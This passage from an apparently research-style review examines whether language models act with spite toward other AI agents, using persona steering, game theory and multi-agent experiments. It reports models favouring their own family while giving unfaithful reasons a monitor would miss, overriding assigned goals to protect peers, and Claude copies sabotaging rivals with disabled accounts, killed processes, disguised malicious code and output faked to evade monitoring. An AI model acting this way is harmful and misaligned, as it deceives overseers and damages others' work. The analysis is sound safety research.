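The responder gives if $s$ is below −1/8, so even a slightly altruistic responder would give. A responder with $s = 0$ keeps everything, and so does one with $s = 1$, which would accept a loss to see the recipient fail. Claude's refusals are consistent with either value, but the reasons it gave sounded more like indifference than spite. In one session it said its "mandate" was to clear its own backlog, although its instructions gave it no such mandate.

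Some of the variation in Claude's behaviour looks like what real concern would produce. In a version of the peer setting where Claude had to choose between its own task and helping another agent, it stayed on its task when the agent expressed little or moderate distress, but almost always helped when the distress was high. As a monitor, it always intervened in a hostile conversation when this left fewer than three other conversations unreviewed, and intervened less often as the number rose. (This result comes from the three conversations, out of six, in which cost made a difference.)

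Other factors are harder to interpret as concern for the recipient. Cassel and colleagues asked Claude to build an evaluation in which a model receives coding tasks that are secretly impossible. Claude voiced concern for the model in 38 per cent of cases when the user gave no reason for the work, 59 per cent when the user mentioned AI safety and 98 per cent when the user mentioned AI welfare, although the treatment of the model was the same each time. In the software-testing setting, describing Claude as a steward for all the agents brought its rate of giving close to the maximum, while making it responsible for its own service brought the rate close to zero.

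Claude also treated some AIs very differently from others. Cassel and colleagues presented it with 66 open models as possible experimental subjects, identifying each only by name. The models ranged in size from 270 million to 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Claude expressed more concern for larger models (rank correlation 0.86), and once size was known, a model's capability did not improve predictions of Claude's concern. When a user asked it to deceive a very small model with a false promise of a charity donation, Claude reasoned that lying to such a model "isn't a meaningful ethical issue".

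The label "AI" therefore covers counterparts that Claude treats very differently. If a researcher steered Claude with a malicious direction and found little harm to an AI victim, the result might hold only for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, or only for another copy of Claude.

Cassel and colleagues are cautious about what causes this behaviour. It could come from a general aversion to text that expresses distress, from helpfulness that extends to other agents, or from an assumption that the agents share a goal. A model might also regard other agents as part of itself. Even when a model says it acted out of concern for welfare, that may not be the real reason. Helping another AI can also conflict with a user's wishes. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) found that all the models they tested would sometimes override their assigned goals to protect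 another model.

### Separating the label from the model

Across the settings, Claude showed regard for recipients from its own family 48 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for other recipients. This difference might come from the label or from how the recipients behaved. For example, Claude recipients could be better at persuading other Claudes to help.

Cassel and colleagues separated these explanations in the procurement setting by lying about the recipient's identity. Two agents buy supplies for the same department. The responder has $12,382 and a shopping list that costs $12,245. The recipient needs $1,987 but has no money and nothing to offer in return for help. The responder's leftover $137 can't buy anything on the recipient's list, so the responder has to give up at least one of its own purchases to help.

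Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8 51 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. In the full comparison, the label had a statistically significant effect and the actual model did not, even though the recipients behaved differently. For example, GPT-5.5 made fewer requests for resources.

Claude's explanations did not reveal this. In 76 per cent of sessions where the label named a Claude model, Claude justified sharing as the efficient choice. In 87 per cent of sessions where the label named another model, Claude justified keeping the money by saying it needed to focus on its own task, although sharing was equally efficient in both cases. Perceived ability doesn't explain the gap either, since Claude rated the capabilities of both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at around 75 out of 100.

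In the software-testing setting, Claude gave capacity to another Claude in 75 per cent of sessions, compared with 26 per cent for the other four models combined. Cassel and colleagues repeated the Claude-to-Claude case 40 times and collected summaries of Claude's reasoning. Claude gave capacity in 27 of these sessions. The summaries mentioned model identity in 21 sessions, and one described both agents as "effectively me". Claude's visible text mentioned identity in only one session. In 14 sessions, Claude stated that identity had influenced its decision, and it gave capacity in all 14.

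So a monitor that reads only an agent's messages could easily miss discrimination against another AI. Projecting the agent's activations onto a direction might detect it, but only if the direction corresponds to whatever causes the discrimination, and these experiments give no evidence that the cause is malice.

Models also favour their own family less consistently than Claude's results suggest. Claude favoured its own family in five of the seven settings, but the difference in the monitor setting did not replicate, and the one in the cluster setting was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini favoured its own family mainly in the manager and peer settings. Grok treated other Groks worse, but Grok recipients rarely asked for help. In the cluster setting, they asked for resources in 23 per cent of runs, while other recipients asked in at least 86 per cent. Across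 all five models in the software-testing setting, responders gave 83 per cent of the time in same-model sessions and 80 per cent of the time in the others, which is not a significant difference.

The false-label experiment tested only Claude as the responder, in one setting. It is good evidence that the label can affect how an AI treats its counterpart, but much weaker evidence that models in general favour their own kind.

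### Similarity, trust and self-interest

The way a counterpart is labeled can change how a model behaves toward it without changing how much the model cares about it. Experiments in which models are told they are playing against themselves, or against something similar, show this more clearly than the welfare settings do.

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, two models receive 10 points each and choose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the players split it equally. For each point contributed, the contributor loses 0.2 points and the other player gains 0.8. In a single round, a selfish player and a spiteful player would both contribute nothing.

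The prompts described each model's opponent as either "another AI agent" or the model itself, by name. In the first two of the three studies, the second description was false, because GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3. The prompts also included an instruction to prioritise the collective good, an instruction to prioritise the model's own payoff, or neither. The table shows the average change in each model's contribution in the first study when the prompt named the model itself instead of "another AI agent", for games in which both players had the same instruction.

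| Model | Collective good | No priority | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +0.51 | +2.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +3.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.19 | +1.96 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +0.11 | +2.64 |

The name lowered contributions from models with the collective instruction and raised them from models with the selfish instruction. Liking the counterpart more would not by itself explain this, because it should have raised contributions under all three instructions. The name may have changed what each model expected the other to do. A model told to be selfish might see that it can gain from cooperating with a player that reasons as it does, while one told to be generous might become suspicious. Long and Teplica are unsure of the cause.

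The effects also depended on details of the prompt. The first study's prompts repeated the opponent's identity every round, and in one game Sonnet 4 wrote that it had received the "SEVENTH reminder". For the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasons. Most of the differences shrank. When both players had the selfish instruction, the effect of the name fell to about half a point for Sonnet 4 and became slightly negative for Llama 4 and Qwen3. In the third study, four copies of the same model actually played one another. Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction contributed more when it was told this, the opposite of what it had done in the first study. None of the studies had a human condition, which Long and Teplica suggest as future work.

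Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, provide more evidence that expectations matter. They had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told the models how similar they were to their counterpart, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the similarity score rose, six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating, which they did by a score between 60 and 80 per cent.

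A perfectly selfish player could do the same. Suppose, for example, that each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that a player believes its counterpart will make the same choice with probability $p$ and will otherwise defect. The expected payoffs are then

$$E(\text{cooperate}) = 3p, \qquad E(\text{defect}) = 1$$

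and a player with $s = 0$ cooperates if $p$ is above one third. If it thinks instead that a dissimilar counterpart would make the opposite choice, defecting is worth $p + 5(1-p)$ and the threshold rises to five sevenths, or about 71 per cent.

This argument follows evidential decision theory, which treats a player's own choice as evidence about the other's. Under causal decision theory, the player should defect anyway, because its choice doesn't affect the other player's. GPT 5.4 mini often reasoned this way and defected even when the similarity score was 100 per cent. Neither its defection nor the other models' cooperation shows hostility or affection toward similar models.

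Kundu and colleagues also had another model classify the players' written reasoning. Maximising one's own payoff was an important reason for all the models. The idea that similar players should expect to make the same choice became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96 per cent of the reasoning. Concern for the players' total welfare was mostly absent. The written reasoning fits the pattern of choices reasonably well, although such reasoning isn't always a faithful account of why a model acts, as Claude's explanations in the procurement setting show.

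But the models did not always use the scores sensibly. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of samples at a similarity of 80 per cent, then less often as similarity increased, until it stopped cooperating. Some models cooperated even when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were only random noise. Mentioning similarity may therefore prompt some of the cooperation without any calculation by the model.

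Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, which found that cooperation depended on whether models expected their counterpart to reach the same conclusion, not on whether it was the same model. According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models that know they are playing a copy of themselves do better in games where they need to choose the same action, but this knowledge can hurt them when they need to choose different ones.

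Expectations about the other player explain Claude's behaviour less easily in the procurement setting, where the recipient has no money and nothing to return, so Claude gains nothing by predicting its choice. Claude might still reason that it should follow a policy it would want other Claudes to follow if it were the one without money. It might also assume that another Claude is working towards the same goal. In either case, it would favour the recipient labelled Claude without caring more about that recipient's welfare or wishing harm on the one labelled GPT.

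### From label effects to malicious directions

Under gated control, the effect of a malicious direction depends on the victim, so information about the victim has to reach the part of the model that makes the decision. Label sensitivity in the procurement setting clearly shows that it did, and the label affected the decision more than anything the recipient did.

A label effect in an unsteered model shows a difference in $b_v$, which in the earlier formula for gating is the model's baseline tendency towards a given victim. It doesn't measure $m_v$, the strength of the direction's effect on that tendency, because nobody has varied the direction. A label effect therefore doesn't establish that malice towards AIs has a separate direction, or even that a malicious direction would be gated.

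The procurement results can illustrate this, although they measure giving rather than harm. Claude gave to recipients labelled Opus 51 per cent of the time and to those labelled GPT-5.5 15 per cent of the time, which correspond to log-odds of about 0.04 and −1.73. Suppose steering Claude with a malicious direction lowered the log-odds of giving by 2 for both labels. The rates would then fall by 39 percentage points to 12 per cent for Opus, and by 13 points to 2 per cent for GPT-5.5. Despite the unequal drops, this would be shared control, with a large additional effect from the label.

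Separate and gated control could produce the same baseline rates. The label could also affect behavior through trust, shared goals or a sense of who is responsible for whom, rather than through malice. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher would have to examine the model's activations under each label, or steer the model and compare the effects.

Withholding help is also weak evidence of a willingness to cause deliberate harm. Most of the experiments with AI counterparts measure how much a model gives, comforts or cooperates. Sun and Zhang's steering results suggest that malice may not simply be the opposite of altruism, so a label that halves a model's generosity might not make it any more willing to cause damage. Of the experiments here, only the android dilemmas have a model choose whether to kill another machine. The reward for killing it is information that protects humans,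 so a decision to shoot may reflect concern for people rather than malice towards the android.

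## When AI agents harm a rival, is malice the cause?

In the android dilemmas, killing another machine yielded information that protected people. Harm between AI agents often serves a purpose like this, so an experiment that only counts attacks can't distinguish a malicious agent from one that is doing its task.

An AI agent might harm a rival from at least four motives. It acts for gain when the harm gets it something it wants, such as the rival's resources. It acts to win when it wants to finish ahead, whether for a prize or for the sake of winning. It retaliates when it harms a party that it thinks has done wrong. It acts from spite when it values the rival's loss in itself, enough to give something up for it. Macé and colleagues count vengefulness as a conditional form of spite, but the distinction is useful here because an agent that only hurts wrongdoers will leave a harmless counterpart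 alone.

### One game with different motives

Suppose two players have 10 points each, and either may pay 1 point to destroy 5 of the other's. In terms of the earlier formula, where $s$ is the weight a player puts on the other's loss, attacking changes the player's utility by

$$\Delta U = -1 + 5s$$

A self-interested player, with $s = 0$, refuses. A spiteful player accepts if $s$ is above 0.2.

The game can also include a prize of 20 points for the higher score, split equally in a tie. If neither player attacks, each ends with 10 points and half the prize, or 20. A player who attacks alone ends with 9 points and the whole prize, or 29, while the rival ends with 5. If both attack, each has 4 points and half the prize, or 14. Whatever the rival does, attacking adds 9 to the attacker's total and takes 15 from the rival's. The self-interested player therefore attacks too, even though both would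 be better off if neither did.

A third version has no prize but lets the attacker keep the 5 points it takes.

| Version | Change in utility from attacking | Attacks if |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed points disappear | −1 + 5s | s > 0.2 |
| Attacker keeps the points | 4 + 5s | s > −0.8 |
| Higher score wins 20 | 9 + 15s | s > −0.6 |

In the second and third versions, even a fairly altruistic player attacks. Harm in a contest therefore doesn't by itself show spite.

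The first version can also mislead if the rival has done something to deserve the attack. A player might have $s = 0$ towards a peaceful rival and $s = 0.5$ towards one that has just attacked it. This player accepts a loss to harm a rival only after provocation, but a researcher who looked only at rivals that had attacked first would see the same choice from a player that is spiteful to everyone.

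A player that wants to finish ahead for its own sake would also pay in the first version, because 9 points to 5 is a lead, but it would then stop. A player with $s$ above 0.2 would pay again and end with 8 points to the rival's 0.

### Harm that pays

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language model agents on a simulated grid, where they spent energy at every step and died when it ran out. The agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or attack. An attack killed another agent and gave its energy to the attacker. The prompt described these rules but gave the agents no goal, not even survival.

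In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and there was no other source of energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50 per cent each. The other five models, two of them Claude models, never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

An agent that stands still loses one unit of energy per step, so killing the other agent roughly doubles the time the attacker has left. If each agent's payoff is its energy, taking the other's 20 units changes the attacker's utility by $20 + 20s$, where $s$ is the weight the attacker puts on the other's loss. This is positive for any $s$ above −1. GPT-4o's attacks are therefore compatible with almost any attitude to the victim, as long as the attacker values the victim's energy less than its own. The agents' messages also sound more like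 need than malice. One agent apologised to its target before attacking, and another wrote that there were "no hard feelings", although it also said that the target had attacked first.

GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent when a sentence added to the prompt told it that it was a player in a simulation game. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that the original attacks came from something like a survival instinct and not from strategic play. If GPT-4o had been attacking to beat the other agent, the word "game" should probably have made it attack more. But the percentages and standard deviations are consistent with six trials per condition, so the drop would be from five attacks to one. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08 for that difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time with or without the sentence.

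Killing other agents when energy was plentiful would be better evidence of spite. In longer simulations with food available, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked other agents, while GPT-4.1 mini did not. But agents could reproduce only while the population was below 60, and their prompt included this rule. Killing a neighbour could therefore make room for offspring as well as provide energy.

The sabotage in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is more elaborate and closer to real work. Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one piece of server software, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Only one language could end up in use, so only one copy could succeed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each of several models.

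All the models quickly assumed that the others were blocking them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to make its own program report the wrong language so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

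An agent with $s = 0$ that cares only about finishing its assignment has a reason to do all of this, even though it looks malicious. The agents may also have been retaliating, since they believed they were under attack. When they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile, they sometimes apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the episodes ended in a truce. This is some evidence against spite, because an agent that valued its rivals' failure would still want them to fail after learning why they had got in its way.

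Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Anthropic attributes this to those models' repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals. Hostility could produce the same escalation, and the experiment has no condition that would distinguish the two explanations. For example, it never tests an agent whose own version is already safely in place, so that further sabotage would gain it nothing. It's also unclear whom the models thought they were harming. One copy of Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access and worried that this might harm "real colleagues".

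Two other experiments in the same work also fit self-interest. In one, Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round and kept matching one another's prices after losing all direct communication, though a seller that wanted its rivals to lose could have undercut them. In the other, agents that shared a job queue flooded it with automated requests to get their own work through. One run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. Each agent could make the queue nearly useless for the others without having any attitude towards them.

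### Defection in the prisoner's dilemma

Uncooperative play is easier to measure at scale, but it has the same problem. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports 826,990 decisions by 25 models across 38 standard games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games of coordination and competition.

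It would be a mistake to read the 1.5 per cent as hostility. The basic game has the same payoffs as the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, from 5 points for a lone defector down to 0 for a lone cooperator. Within a single round, defecting instead of cooperating changes a player's utility by

$$\Delta U = 2 + 3s \;\text{ if the other cooperates,} \qquad \Delta U = 1 + 4s \;\text{ if the other defects}$$

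Both are positive whenever $s$ is zero or more. A purely selfish player defects every time, and so does a player with $s = 1$. A low cooperation rate can show that a model isn't very altruistic, or doesn't expect cooperation to benefit it later, but it can't show that the model is spiteful.

The round-by-round results suggest that at least some models acted strategically. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent of the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer punish it. The end of any reason to cooperate is a much more likely explanation than a sudden wish to hurt the other player. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round.

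The 48-fold range also needs caution because it pools ten cooperation games, only four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the models at the two ends faced different opponents. GPT-5 Nano played other language models as well as fixed strategies, whereas Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the other player's last move. Opus cooperated 93 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after the other player had defected. Ignoring first rounds, these figures imply an overall rate of about 49 per cent against opponents that cooperate half the time and 84 per cent against opponents that cooperate nine times in ten. The prompt referred only to "another player", so the rates don't measure how models treat a counterpart they believe to be an AI.

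*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) provides a better test of whether lower cooperation comes from malice, because it measures both cooperation and costly punishment. It compares models that reason at length before answering with related models that don't. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in only 16. But o1 was also less willing to give up some of its own payoff to reduce another player's, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it had cooperated less because it was more malicious. It punished players who had defected against it in 4 of 100 trials, compared with 13 for GPT-4o, and players who had defected against someone else in 59, compared with 98.

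We would expect both changes if o1 simply paid more attention to its own payoff. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its reasoning version showed the same pattern. In the DeepSeek and Claude families, reasoning also lowered cooperation, but it made the models punish more in some games and less in others. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

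### Punishing wrongdoers

Punishment looks more like spite than defection does, because the punisher gives up points and gets none in return. In Li and Shirado's direct punishment game, the punisher gives up 1 point for every 5 removed from the other player, the same ratio as in the destruction example, so choosing to punish implies an $s$ above 0.2 towards that player. Gemini 2.0 Flash punished in all 100 trials. Yet when it could share an endowment with a player who had done nothing, it gave away 47 per cent on average. A model with one fixed, positive $s$ would have given nothing, so Gemini's willingness to cause a loss must depend on what the other player has done.

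GPT-4o's punishments also look more like norm enforcement than personal revenge. An agent seeking revenge should punish most when it is the victim, but GPT-4o was more than seven times as likely to punish on someone else's behalf as on its own. The two games may differ in other ways that matter, though.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied punishment by bystanders in more detail. In each trial, one player divided 30 points with another, either equally or in their own favour, from 16–14 up to 20–10. The model, as an observer with 10 points of its own, could spend between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The victim of an unfair division got nothing back, and every trial involved new players, so the observer couldn't benefit from changing a player's later behaviour. Four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) made 60 such decisions in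 each of 1,017 roles, and people faced the same decisions for comparison.

The equal divisions make this one of the few designs that can separate spite from punishment. Removing 15 points from a fair divider at a price of $c$ changes the observer's utility by $-c + 15s$, so when the price is zero, a player with any positive $s$ should remove the points. But the models mostly accepted equal divisions, and their rate of punishment jumped when the split became 16–14. A model that would pay 9 points to punish a 16–14 split would need an $s$ above 0.56 towards that divider, even though the divider took only one point more than a fair share. The models punished harshly and more often than people did, but they didn't show a general wish for others to lose.

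The price of punishing affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose, which no fixed value of $s$ would produce. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may be applying a learned rule that unfairness deserves punishment, adjusting little for its cost. Most of the results come from models playing a particular person, because the prompts gave each one a human participant's age, gender and psychological test scores, and nothing in the game identified the dividers as AIs.

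Models also punished more when the researchers asked them to rate their feelings during the task. If a malicious persona direction partly encodes anger, a researcher who tested the steered model only on unfair players would overestimate how spiteful it had become.

### Which designs can detect spite?

To detect spite, an experiment has to let the agent harm a victim that has done nothing wrong, and doing so must leave the agent worse off, with no benefit to it now or later. The experiment must also let researchers rule out confusion, because a model that misunderstands the rules will sometimes harm both itself and others by accident.

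Few experiments meet all these conditions. *neuralFOMO* (2025) contains a transcript in which Qwen-3-30B gives up 4 points to lower its opponent's score, which the paper calls spite-driven. But Qwen had been cooperating until the opponent made an aggressive move, so it may have been retaliating. The paper also says the model put its relative position above its own score, which is a motive to win. A single exchange can't show which motive led to the move.

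Offers in negotiations are ambiguous too. According to *Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026), researchers often regard a very low offer combined with a very high demand as spiteful, because it puts both sides' payoffs at risk by making an agreement less likely. But a greedy player that expects the other side to accept anything would make the same offer.

The best candidate for spite among language models comes from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), in which models played a game where players contribute to a common pool and can then punish one another. Models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters tended to punish the players who had contributed most. The effect was strongest in the smallest model, where each extra unit a player contributed was associated with 0.62 more units of punishment received, compared with 0.41 in the 14-billion model. The pattern appeared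 in the first round, before there were any earlier rounds to retaliate for. A wish to win doesn't explain the choice of target very well either, since the largest contributors in such games usually have the lowest scores before punishment.

Confusion could also explain why the small models punished high contributors. The paper describes the punishment as a reflex aimed at the most conspicuous contributor, and a 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors instead. If small models assign the largest penalty to the largest number in the prompt, they would produce the same pattern without malice.

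Experiments with people offer a cleaner model. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could spend up to 40 of their own tokens to destroy another person's bonus of 100 tokens, at a rate of 5 destroyed for every 1 spent. The instructions stressed that nobody gained financially from this. The design rules out gain and any prize for winning as motives, and the rate again puts the threshold at $s = 0.2$. It doesn't rule out disapproval, which the experimenters wanted to measure, since the targets had got their answers from a language model and may have seemed not to deserve the money. Using targets who had plainly earned the bonus would test general spite better.

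### Why a malice direction might not change strategic harm

None of these experiments measured or steered a malicious direction, but they affect what a steering result would mean. Suppose shared control is true in its simplest form, so that one direction sets $s$ to the same value for every victim, human or AI. Suppose also that a model starts with $s = 0.5$ and that subtracting the direction lowers $s$ to 0.

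Subtracting the direction lowers the utility of attacking from 1.5 to −1 in the destruction game without a prize, so the model stops attacking. With a prize of 20, the utility falls from 16.5 to 9, and the model still attacks. If choices are instead probabilistic, with the probability of attacking equal to $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta U})$, subtracting the direction lowers the attack rate from 82 to 27 per cent in the first game but leaves it above 99.9 per cent in the second. The direction controls all of the model's spite, but a researcher who tested it only in the game with a prize would conclude that it had no effect on harm to AIs.

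Adding the direction to a model with $s = 0$ has the same problem in reverse. The model already attacks in the contest, so its attack rate can barely rise. A failure to change behaviour in a contest is therefore weak evidence for separate control.

Removing spite would also not be enough to make the model peaceful, because it would only make the model indifferent to its rival's payoff. Peace in the contest would require enough altruism to push $s$ below −0.6, which means that the model would have to care about its rival's payoff more than half as much as about its own. Some strategic harm might also depend more on beliefs than on values. The Claude copies that made peace over the server software did so after they changed their minds about why the others were interfering, and a direction that sets $s$ need not affect that judgement.

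A real malicious direction probably does more than set $s$. The evil answers collected by Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that it mainly encourages harm as a means to an end. If so, steering a model with it could increase attacks in contests where the model had held back.

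## What happens when persona directions are steered in games?

Without a direct test, the closest causal evidence comes from studies that steered models towards gentler traits, mainly altruism, forgiveness and agreeableness, while the models played games. These studies can show whether a direction that changes what a model writes also changes what it does when money or punishment is at stake. How much they show about malice depends on what each direction contrasts with kindness.

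### From moral dilemmas to money

Sun and Zhang added their altruism direction, built from everyday moral dilemmas, while Qwen 2.5-7B played six games. In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give "Agent 2", who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering, and as much as $55 at a steering strength of $\beta = 3$. Offers also rose in the ultimatum game, where Agent 2 can reject the split and leave both players with nothing, and in an apology game, where the model has caused Agent 2 to lose $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. The model also cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma.

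The direction still had an effect when the required answer changed from prose in the dilemmas to a number or a move in the games. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use a malicious direction in the same way, because Li and colleagues found that emergent misalignment weakens as prompts get further from the training data.

The model's explanations changed along with its choices. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at $\beta = -3$ and almost never at $\beta = 3$. The word "kind" appeared about once per response at $\beta = 3$. The average gift of $55 is more than half, so a habit of splitting evenly can't explain all of the increase.

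### Why subtracting altruism did so little

Steering in the opposite direction was much less effective. Qwen became slightly more self-interested down to $\beta = -2$, but below that its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. Because strong steering in either direction raised offers, some of the increase at $\beta = 3$ could also come from disturbing the model. The change in its reasoning makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but Sun and Zhang don't report the effect of a random direction of the same length.

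They suggest two reasons for the weak effect of subtraction. Qwen may already be self-interested by default, since its activations looked much the same with no instruction as with an instruction to be selfish. Alternatively, altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions, so removing one doesn't add the other.

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, in the dictator game. Without steering, it gave away 46.4 per cent of its money on average. Adding their direction moved the gift towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved the gift towards zero.

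Qwen started with less room to lower its gift than Llama did, at most $15 compared with about $46. Subtraction may therefore have looked weak in Qwen because its gift had little room to fall. This doesn't explain why Qwen's offers rose again under strong negative steering, but the incoherence that Sun and Zhang saw at the extremes might.

The results could also differ because the directions were built from different contrasts. Sun and Zhang contrasted long answers about helping people. Zhang and colleagues contrasted two dictator game prompts that differed in a single word, "generous" or "selfish", so their direction explicitly represents how a selfish player divides money.

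### A direction found inside the game

Zhang and colleagues recorded Llama's activations at the last token of each prompt in a pair and broke down the difference with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network OpenAI used to find the toxic persona feature. They repeated this with eight more pairs, which varied the amount of money, the wording of the task, or the adjectives. From the features that changed in the same direction in all nine pairs, they selected the 2,048 most strongly associated with the contrast, or 0.024 per cent of the autoencoder's features.

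Next, the researchers sorted the 2,048 features by the tasks that activated them. Of these, 328 were relatively more active on problems that need several steps of reasoning, and 327 on quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. To test which ones mattered, the researchers ran the model with the "generous" prompt but replaced the values of selected features with their values from the "selfish" prompt. This lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points for the reasoning features, 1 point for the quick-judgement features, and 0.6 points for a random set of the remaining candidates.

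The researchers also looked at the words that each feature made more likely. Many features promoted words with negative sentiment, including "hate" and "sad", but changing the sentiment features had little effect on the gift. Changing features that promoted words such as "zero", "split" and "equal" had a substantial effect. In this game, selfishness seems to have depended more on how the model approached the division than on any ill feeling towards the other player. The negative words also included "sorry", "regret" and "guilt", so this isn't a clean test of hatred.

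Finally, they combined the 655 sorted features into one steering vector per layer and used the same vectors in other games, without instructing the model to be generous or selfish.

| Game | What the model decides | Effect of adding the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game with a multiplier | How much to give when the recipient gets a quarter, or four times, the amount | Gives more |
| Public goods game | How much of $20 to put into a pool that benefits four players | Contributes more |
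| Trust game | How much of $100 to send to a player who receives triple and may return some | Sends more |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | How much of $100 to offer | Offers more |
| Ultimatum game, responder | The lowest offer it will accept | Demands more |

Adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects in each game. In the trust game, for example, Llama sent 16.4 per cent of its money without steering, 43.2 per cent when the researchers added the direction, and 2.8 per cent when they subtracted it. Steering barely changed its answers to three numerical puzzles, so the direction didn't simply make the model write larger numbers.

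The transfer here is between more similar settings than in Sun and Zhang's work, from one money game to several others. It shows that the direction isn't specific to the dictator game, but it can't show that a direction extracted from conversation would have the same effect. The prompts described the counterpart only as "another player".

### What the model does and what it expects

The increase in the trust game is harder to interpret than the increase in the dictator game, because steering may have made Llama more optimistic about what the other player would return, or more willing to take risks, rather than more generous.

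Sun and Zhang looked at expectations separately. They built two more directions by asking Qwen to assume either that people are generous and forgiving or that they are selfish and hold grudges. They then rewrote the games so that the model predicted what Agent 2 would do. In the dictator game, for example, it predicted how much it would receive instead of deciding how much to give.

The expectation directions changed these predictions more than the original altruism and forgiveness directions did, and more often in the intended way. The two sets of directions overlapped, so the model's representations of its own conduct and of how others will behave aren't entirely separate. Sun and Zhang report the comparison only for predictions, so their results don't show whether steering a model to predict more generosity from others also makes it more generous.

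A malicious direction could have a similar overlap, so some of a steered model's attacks might be pre-emptive, as they might have been under steering towards anger. If the "evil" direction changed the model's expectations about people but not about AIs, the model could attack them at different rates even if it were equally malicious towards both.

### When words and choices come apart

In the apology game, steering towards altruism affected how the model's answers sounded much more than what it paid. Between $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 5$, the altruism ratings from GPT-4.1-mini tripled, while compensation rose by only 50 per cent.

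The gap between ratings and choices was wider for forgiveness. Sun and Zhang built this direction by contrasting answers that emphasise second chances with ones that emphasise accountability. They tested it in eight situations, most of which involved a counterpart that had behaved badly. Adding the direction raised forgiveness ratings in all the games, but the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust games, the partner-choice game and the costly punishment game.

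The trust games help explain how this happened. Agent 2 had kept all the money, with or without an apology. Without steering, Qwen tended to sympathise with Agent 2's difficulties and think about what it could gain by investing again. With strong steering, Qwen wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious amount, around $30, as a sign of trust. The judge rated this highly forgiving, although Agent 2 received less than it did without steering.

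In the punishment game, steering towards forgiveness made the model more willing to pay to reduce Agent 2's money. Researchers judging the direction only by the model's language would have expected the opposite.

The contrast used to build the direction may be partly responsible. The instructions for unforgiving answers recommended healthy scepticism, appropriate boundaries and treating past behaviour as information about a person's character, rather than revenge. The direction may therefore capture whether an answer talks about broken trust warmly or warily, but not whether it favours punishing someone or sparing them.

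Claude's treatment of other agents already suggested that a malicious direction might affect insults more than material harm. The forgiveness results show that steering can also push words and choices in opposite directions, so a malicious direction could increase sabotage while making a model's messages more polite. The usual method of finding these directions doesn't prevent this, because it selects training examples by how evil the text sounds to another model.

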